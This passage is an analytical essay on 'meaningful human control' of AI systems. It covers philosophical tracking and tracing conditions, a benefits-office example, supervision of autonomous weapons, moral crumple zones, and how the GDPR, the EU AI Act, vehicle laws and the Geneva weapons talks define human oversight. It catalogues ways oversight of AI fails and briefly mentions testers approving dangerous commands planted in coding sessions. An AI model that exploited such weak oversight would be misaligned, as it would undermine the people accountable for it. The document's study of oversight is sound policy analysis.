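The first condition, in its adapted version, is called "tracking". It requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room just before the end. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, takes it for the live match, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer does win later that day. Her belief that he is the champion is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

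A decision system has to track both the facts of each case and the reasons of the people behind it. One image classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI system that refuses people because it misreads foreign birth certificates has a similar fault, even if most of those people happen to be ineligible. An outside firm that happens to share the managers' goal but would ignore their instructions doesn't track the managers' reasons.

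No system responds perfectly, so someone has to decide how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the answer to vary. A care robot, for example, would need to respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop would. They also point out that simpler surroundings can improve tracking. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under control on a road that has none. The benefits office could similarly send every claim with a foreign certificate to a caseworker.

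### Tracing

The second condition is called "tracing" because responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is still responsible because he was sober when he decided to drink and knew that he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to chains of people. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

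The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits exactly but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, because they have had too little training with it. Each group meets only one of the two requirements for tracing, which leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon.

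Tracing can establish responsibility without control. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for a crash even if he wasn't in control of the car when it happened. A system therefore has to pass both the tracking and tracing tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these as necessary conditions for meaningful control, not a complete definition.

### The manager and the caseworker

Suppose the manager in arrangement E counts a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong payment, which puts the cut-off for paying at 1/4. If she decided it was five times as bad, the cut-off would fall to 1/6, and a claimant with a 20% chance of having a valid claim would be paid instead of refused. The manager has tried the system on a thousand old claims and knows what it tends to misread. She signed the rules knowing that claimants and parliament would hold her to account for them. Although she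 will never open a file, she does well on both tests.

The caseworker in arrangement B approves 46 recommendations a day from one-page summaries. One claimant has enclosed a letter explaining that her employer reported the same wages twice, which is a strong reason to pay her, but the summary leaves it out. The caseworker would sign the refusal with or without the letter, so her approval doesn't track that reason. She also doesn't know how the software chooses what goes into a summary. She has less control over the decision than the manager does, even though she is closer to it and the refusal can't take effect without her.

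B may have the same gap as the example of the programmers and commanders. The managers don't test the software thoroughly because caseworkers check every recommendation, but the caseworkers don't check thoroughly because they assume the managers have tested it.

With different details, the comparison reverses. A caseworker who opens the files can respond to a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which a manager in E can't do. If the manager never looks at the results, she won't find out that the system misreads foreign certificates. She may still pass the tracing test, since she was "in the position to understand" the problem and could have looked. That makes her responsible for the wrong refusals, much as the driver is responsible for the crash, but it doesn't give her control over them.

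### Whose reasons count

The people behind a system often want different things. A minister may want to save money, while parliament has promised support to everyone who qualifies. If the AI system refuses all doubtful claims, it responds to the minister's reasons rather than parliament's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as those reasons are human and relevant. They accept that a system under meaningful control can do wrong. In their example, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, so she controls it and is culpable.

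That verdict is sensible, but it depends on an inconsistent use of "relevant". In the commander's case, the relevant reasons are those of the person who deploys the system, however bad they are. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead mean the reasons the car ought to respond to, so it should follow society's traffic rules rather than a driver's private interpretation of them. The minister's system is under meaningful control in the first sense but not in the second, because it ignores what parliament decided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about values may therefore disagree about whether a system is under control.

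Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that later work arranged the reasons by distance from the system. A driver's reasons for braking now are "proximal", while society's norms about safe roads are "distal". The scale helps designers list the reasons a system might have to respond to, but it doesn't settle which should take priority. It would be clearer to say who has control in each case, for example that the minister, not parliament, controls how the system treats doubtful claims.

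### Making the tests usable

An office has little use for a test of control if it can't tell whether it has passed. Calvert, a transport researcher, tries to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can apply to any autonomous system. His framework places the technology and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the surroundings the system works in. Government, regulators and the wider public are furthest out. At each level, the designer asks who can influence the system, how, and whether they have the knowledge and ability to do it well.

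The framework also includes two ways for control to improve. Users and learning systems can get better through experience, as when caseworkers discover which documents the software misreads. People further away can make deliberate changes, for example by retraining the software or the caseworkers after a critical report. The original theory had no backup arrangements for when control fails, and Calvert adds them.

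Tracing has been easier to measure than tracking. Calvert describes earlier work on automated driving that scored how much meaningful control each person involved could exert. He concedes that his own framework captures tracking less well, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. An office could therefore score well for its well-trained, accountable staff while its software kept refusing people with foreign certificates.

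The office could measure part of tracking with altered files. It might take 200 old claims, change one fact in each that ought to reverse the decision, and count how many decisions change. Suppose 180 do in arrangement E. In B, the recommendation changes in 140 cases and the caseworkers correct ten of the other 60, so 150 decisions change. E then tracks these facts 90% of the time and B only 75%, even though B has a person in the loop. In a second set of files, the office could change only the country that issued the birth certificate, which shouldn't affect any decision. Tests like these cover only the reasons someone thought to include.

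### Supervising a targeting system

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people who supervise AI targeting systems can exercise this kind of control. She also starts from Fischer and Ravizza, but applies their conditions to the operator at the screen. The operator must know enough to foresee what may happen, and the decision must be the operator's own, free of undue influence. Schwarz thinks three features of these systems make these conditions harder to meet.

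People handle routine events with quick, automatic reasoning, in which they ignore missing evidence and fit fragments of information into a familiar story. Slower deliberation can correct this, but people are less likely to deliberate when a computer system is faster and more autonomous.

Control also depends on what the operator can know. If a human commander orders a strike, the operator probably knows something about the commander's training and prejudices, and may notice when an order deserves a challenge. She knows far less about the data behind a machine's recommendation. Experience with the system might help, but frequent software updates can make that experience out of date.

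The third is speed. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews do by hand. A crew member would still choose from the machine's list of "objects of interest". Suppose a crew working by hand takes 30 seconds, including 12 to decide whether to fire. To finish in 10 seconds, the crew would have to decide faster, even if the machine did everything else instantly.

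Schwarz concludes that military AI may weaken people's capacity for moral judgement, though she still values meaningful human control as a legal safeguard. Her evidence comes from research on how people use computers and from the stated aims of weapons programmes, not from observing targeting crews at work. It gives good reason to doubt that an operator in a hurry will exercise control, but it doesn't show that nobody in the chain can.

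Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic weapons of 2018 couldn't track the reasons that the laws of war require, at least in unpredictable surroundings. They also think a commander who chose the weapon and its limits earlier might have enough control, even if no one approves each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that commanders can do this well yet. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software, and she may not be able to do so even if a procedure requires it.

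### Planning and design together

The philosopher Steven Umbrello thinks that people who raise such doubts are looking for control in the wrong place. He describes control at two levels of abstraction, or ways of looking at the same system. The operational level covers military planning, in which people choose targets, estimate the harm to civilians and set limits. The design level covers whether the weapon responds to those people's reasons and whether responsibility for its actions traces back to someone.

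His account of the operational level relies on work by Merel Ekelhof. Calvert reports that she argued that control in the military is distributed and needs no direct link to the weapon. In her example, a pilot attacks a military compound at night through thick cloud. Before take-off, planners tell her the coordinates, the estimated civilian harm and which bombs to use. She flies within range of the target and releases the bombs when the computer suggests, without seeing what they hit. She operates the aircraft, but the planners have made nearly all the decisions that matter morally. In Umbrello's view, replacing her with a machine would remove very little human control.

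Both levels are necessary because careful plans don't help if the weapon doesn't follow them, and designers can't make a weapon respond to the right reasons until planners tell them what those reasons are. Umbrello therefore wants planners to take part in the design. If a weapon then killed more civilians than the plan allowed, investigators could look for the mistake in the estimate or in the weapon's response to its limits.

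Planning answers the objection about speed well, because planners can deliberate for days before a machine acts in seconds. It helps less with Schwarz's point about knowledge, since the planners also have to understand the system. It is weakest when targets appear without warning. Umbrello concedes that planning may not give enough control over ground weapons in changing situations, and ATLAS was meant for ground vehicles. Control by the military as a whole satisfies the tracing condition only if at least one person in it understands both the weapon and her own responsibility.

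### When more control is worse

Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that control has several dimensions. It can be direct or indirect. A driver directly controls where a car goes, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur controls it indirectly. Someone who knows that a run in the forest cheers her up can also control her mood indirectly, even though she can't simply decide to be in a good mood. Control can also be robust or fragile. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when she is tired, whereas a beginner may have control only in good conditions.

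Whether a caseworker or a manager has more robust control over refusals depends on what goes wrong. The caseworker controls each refusal directly, but may lose that control on a busy afternoon. The manager's indirect control doesn't weaken during the day, but it fails for three months when parliament changes the income rules and the supplier can't keep up.

Nyholm also doubts that more control is always better. A self-driving car that obeyed every spoken order would stop in the middle of a motorway if a passenger told it to. His moral objection is that controlling another person is usually wrong. Self-control is good, perhaps even for its own sake, and directing an AI system may resemble it if the system is an extension of the user's own agency. But Nyholm thinks that complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person could symbolise something wrong, even though he is sceptical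 that robots will ever be persons. Since giving up control might be unsafe, he suggests not building humanlike robots without a strong reason.

Daniela Vacek replies that people neither want nor need complete control. Even a jealous partner who wants to decide whom the other person meets doesn't want to decide how often they blink. Complete control over an AI system would also defeat the purpose of having one. People reasonably want considerable control within limits, and Vacek points out that this is often acceptable even over other people. The head of a research project should make sure that the team does its work, and a teacher may stop a pupil from cheating, but neither may choose the friends of the people they supervise. Vacek leaves open whether controlling a humanlike robot is more like managing an employee or dominating a partner.

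The idea of limits is also useful for ordinary supervision. A manager who ordered her caseworkers to approve every recommendation would have more control over how many claims they cleared, but she would lose the independent judgement she employs them for.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

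A moral crumple zone, in which the wrong person takes the blame, can hide a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. If a newspaper reports that the woman whose wages were counted twice had her claim refused, the office can truthfully say that a caseworker approved the refusal. The caseworker's name is on the decision, and the people who designed the summary are harder to find. The office may discipline the caseworker and leave the summaries as they are, so the next claimant with an explanatory letter will probably be refused too.

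Applying the tracing condition carelessly could make this worse. An office might have each caseworker sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever she approves. She would then know that others would blame her, but she still wouldn't understand what the software leaves out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant control is unfair and may fail in court, since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention.

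The operator still bears some responsibility. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that people who work with automated systems should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, so designers have to make such a check possible. If a caseworker has nine minutes for a file that takes 20 to read properly, she can tell within a week that she can't read the files as her signature implies she has, and she should say so. If her manager then leaves the workload unchanged, the manager is mainly responsible for the next refusal she signs without reading the file properly.

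## How laws and arms talks define human control

Legislators and diplomats have also had to decide whether someone who signs refusals without time to read the files is in control. Their rules differ on whose control matters, what power that person needs and when, and what counts as failure.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a benefit does. The right has three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the automated decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand afterwards that a human intervene, give their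 side and contest the result.

Most cases depend on how the word "solely" is interpreted. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a person's signature alone doesn't take a decision outside the article. Otherwise, an office could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". The person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture". She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. In arrangement B, a caseworker who approves 46 recommendations a day from one-page summaries has the authority and perhaps the competence, but not the data. Her refusals probably still count as solely automated, even though none takes effect without her approval.

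Once a person's involvement is genuine, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant loses the rights that go with it. This rule is reasonable if a caseworker actually judged the claim, but it also gives an office a reason to exaggerate what its caseworkers do.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. Had the court agreed, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could have explained the score but wouldn't have had to.

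The court didn't specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. If a score and a loan officer each judged 95% of applications correctly and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 90% of applications even if the officer never saw the score. A more revealing test would be to change only the score in each file and count how many decisions change.

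### The British and Californian tests

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

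Under the Act, organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, as long as they inform people, let them object and offer human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A token reviewer may therefore hide an automated decision that is illegal in the EU, but in Britain the decision is more likely to be legal and subject to safeguards.

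California's privacy regulator has spelled its test out. Its rules cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about such things as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human decision-maker counts only if she

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
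- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose a letting company's software screens 60 applicants a day. The agent who signs the rejections is trained and may overrule the software, but the log shows that she opened only four of the 60 applications. She meets the first and third conditions, training and authority, for every applicant, but meets the second, review, for only four. An inspector can check training and authority from the company's documents, but needs evidence about each decision to check whether anyone reviewed it. Review is also the condition a token reviewer is most likely to fail. A British court could reach the same result from the single word "meaningful", but the company would find that result harder to predict.

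### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system rather than the individual decision. Article 14 sets out the human oversight that "high-risk" AI systems must allow. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the Act would cover the benefits office. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the office is the "deployer".

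These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring or public benefits. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 says oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

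Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

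The words "safe state" matter to a benefits office because stopping the system also stops payments, unless someone else can decide the claims. Point (b) is the weakest of the five because people can know about automation bias and still be affected by it.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each let through 20% of false matches and they erred independently, 4% would get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph won't err independently, so the real figure would be higher. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where false matches can do great harm.

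Article 14 mainly regulates the product, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together they ensure that an overseer is able to step in, but not that she will use that ability. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions, for example, could have refused them. The caseworker with her one-page summaries might therefore satisfy Article 14 if the system lets her open the file and reject the recommendation, even though her approvals are too superficial to count as human involvement under the GDPR.

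### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken or misleading, and illustrates each with a case.

| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers foresaw | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
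| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | The accuracy of 27 radiologists fell significantly when an AI tool suggested wrong readings |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a reoffending score, although the decision was theirs |
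| Operators have authority to decide | An advisory group couldn't change the algorithm behind Britain's 2020 exam grades |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system they had little training in |
| Operators have workable means of overriding | Polish job advisers could reclassify jobseekers, but some managers forbade it |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
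| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading a domestic violence score |
| Operators are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when her test car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff under pressure for volume passed debt notices without proper review |

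These cases illustrate how oversight fails but not how often, and some are imperfect examples. The exam advisers never operated the grading system, and the Polish advisers seem to have lacked permission to override the system more than the technical means. The EDPS does not offer a legal interpretation, but its list is useful for checking what the AI Act covers. Article 14 deals with means of overriding and Article 26 with authority and training, but neither deals directly with a supervisor's motives.

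That gap matters because employers shape those motives. The EDPS cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A provider could meet every clause of Article 14 and still sell its system to an office that rewards caseworkers for speed.

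The EDPS wants deployers to presume that a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on recommendations, a position close to the SCHUFA ruling. It also calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, which is a higher standard than Article 14's list of abilities.

### Drivers and remote supervisors

Lawmakers long assumed that every car had a driver. Since 2017, German law has also treated a person as the driver if she switches on a highly automated driving function and no longer steers. She may turn her attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the car prompts her or when she obviously needs to.

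Another German law, from 2021, allows cars with no driver in approved areas under "technical supervision". The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car first puts itself into a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor does nothing, the car stays where it is.

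Under German law, the car's supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, since her duties begin when the car signals. The car must also check any manoeuvre she specifies and refuse it if it would endanger someone. This veto makes sense because she sees the street through a camera, but it would be alarming if nobody had tested the system's judgement.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses monitoring to distinguish a driver from a supervisor. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". If a company's staff watched each car on a screen, ready to brake, the cars would not count as self-driving.

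The Act then divides the driver's responsibilities:

- The company behind the automated system answers for how the car drives.
- A "user-in-charge" sits where she could take control. She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but she has to take over within a set time after it tells her to, and from then on she is responsible as a driver.
- If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them.

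The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Both countries match a supervisor's duties to the powers she has, which makes it harder to blame her for a crash she had no chance to prevent. But someone still has to decide how much warning drivers get before they must take over, and if it is too short, slower drivers will be responsible for a car they don't yet control.

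### Control or judgement over weapons

Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The US Department of Defense uses different wording. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

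American officials told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon. They also argued that people can judge whether to use force without controlling the weapon by hand, and that automation can carry out a commander's intentions more accurately. The 2023 version of the directive does set some firm requirements. Weapons must undergo realistic testing, and they must keep to the time and area their commanders intend or else break off or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

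Suppose a commander studies the intelligence carefully and releases a weapon for two hours over 30 square kilometres where she expects only enemy tanks. She has exercised judgement, but if a refugee convoy drives in after 40 minutes and nobody can recall the weapon, she has no control over what it does to the refugees. People who prefer the term "judgement" would reply that she should have foreseen the convoy or chosen a shorter time. Those who prefer "control" want somebody to be able to respond when the convoy appears.

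### The Geneva draft

Diplomats have discussed these phrases for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has worked by consensus on a draft text.

The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It prohibited using them if nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the laws of war require. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures by which states should ensure this:

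1. The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human being assesses the legal obligations.
2. Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
4. People can deactivate it in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
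5. It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Because of the "and/or" in the fourth measure, a weapon that shut itself down after two hours could satisfy it even if nobody could recall the weapon when the convoy arrived. The second measure might still rule out the mission.

The definition might also exclude a weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, because someone does intervene. An earlier draft had also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", a clause that the British campaign organisation Article 36 (2024) supported because it closed this loophole. The December text no longer contained the clause. European data protection law closed the same loophole in 2018.

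At its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group changed the main phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records a long exchange over the change. Israel welcomed it, saying the old wording suggested ongoing human control of the weapon. Britain argued that people are only one of several mechanisms of control and that the essential thing is to keep human judgement. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" before both nouns.

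Another proposal was that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that missiles can reach an air-defence system within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Panama had already argued for keeping the concept of human control, which it considered necessary to determine who would be responsible for a war crime.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a position between them. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but people must control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. This addresses Singapore's objection, because a commander who sets an air-defence system to fire only at missiles from one direction for ten minutes can anticipate what it will hit without approving each shot.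 The same reasoning doesn't cover a weapon that searches 30 square kilometres for two hours, because its commander can't anticipate what it will hit.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later summed up the central requirement as control and human judgement sufficient to ensure compliance with the law, in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, he had explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. The United Nations transcript shows that the definition still covers a weapon when people choose only a category of targets, rather than a particular formation, and the weapon selects from that category.

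Austria complained that a few delegations had secured deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch also found, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two further limits on autonomous weapons in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first was a ban on those that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while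 it carries troops in the morning, but it could be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it. Both limits would make control easier by reducing what a commander has to foresee.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. The Red Cross had called for binding rules within a year. The delegates announced a compromise at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

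The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; states should choose their own forms of human control |
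| Turkey | The text creates no new legal standard and shouldn't lead to a treaty |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol |
| Red Cross | Binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A treaty, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

Most states that have taken a position want binding rules, but the size of that majority depends on what campaigners count. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. During the conference it recorded 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the coalition's worldwide total as 130, against about a dozen opponents. The majority couldn't impose a mandate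 because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single party block one.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and one campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger". The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as even Russia agrees, so NPR goes a little too far in concluding that the weapons will remain unregulated for at least two years. But no treaty specifies what a commander must be able to do with an autonomous weapon before using it.

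### Why the terms stay open

Lawmakers have good reasons not to define control precisely. A ten-minute air-defence mission and a two-hour search for tanks need different safeguards, and so do a film recommendation and a benefit refusal. Technology also changes faster than treaties. The word "decision" in Article 22 was broad enough for the Court of Justice to apply it to credit scores, which a list of approved procedures might have missed. Organisations may also be tempted to do only what a precise list requires.

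Vague wording is also useful in diplomacy because it lets governments that disagree agree to the same text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted the September text. Some of them would probably have rejected more exact wording.

Open terms leave it unclear how much states agreed to. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on EJIL: Talk!, raises the possibility of "Consensus Without Agreement" in its title. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control don't require constant direct human control and add nothing to existing law. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" make safeguards optional, and Canada partly confirmed this concern by denying that the measures were cumulative obligations. Open terms also favour whoever applies them first, usually the army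 or office that wants to use the system.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in January that describing the required control matters more than naming it. That seems right, since rules can specify what someone must be able to do while leaving the method open. California does this for decisions about individuals. The Red Cross wants the Geneva measures to do the same by setting a minimum that every weapon must meet in a form that suits it.

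### Presence, capacity and results

A rule can test whether a person is there, whether she could change the outcome, or how well things turn out.

| Rule | Which person | What power | When | What counts as failure | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever takes the decision | Changing it, knowing all the relevant data | Before it takes effect; sometimes on request afterwards | Token involvement without a valid exception | Presence, tightened towards capacity |
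| British data Act | Anyone involved in the decision | Not defined beyond "meaningful" | As above | Automating without the safeguards | Presence of a certain quality |
| California's rules | The human decision-maker | Interpreting, reviewing and changing the output | Before the decision | Treating a decision as human when a condition is missing | Capacity, and its use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers the deployer assigns | Understanding, overriding, stopping | During use | A system that doesn't enable them | Capacity; presence too for biometric matches |
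| German driverless cars | The technical supervisor | Approving manoeuvres, deactivating | When the car signals | Not responding to the signal | Presence and capacity |
| British vehicle Act | The company, the user-in-charge or the operator | Depends on the role | Throughout, or after a demand to take over | An unsafe car, or a user who doesn't take over | Results for the car, capacity for the user |
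| US directive | Commanders and operators | "Appropriate" judgement over force | Mostly before the weapon acts | A design that doesn't allow it | Capacity |
| Geneva drafts | Those responsible for the attack | Anticipating and limiting effects | Before and during the attack | Effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Capacity, judged by expected effects |

A person's presence is the easiest thing to prove but also to fake, so most of the newer rules test the person's capacity to control the system, which an inspector can check before anyone is harmed. Only California's rules and the EU's data protection guidelines clearly require the person to use that capacity in each case. Only the British vehicle Act makes a comparison of results central, and it compares cars with drivers rather than one supervisor with another.

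If the benefits office met Article 14 and still refused a woman with a good claim, she could appeal against the refusal under benefits law. To show that the oversight had also failed, she would have to prove that the system had kept its overseers from understanding or overruling it. Showing that they had missed her case, and perhaps 200 others that month, would not be enough.
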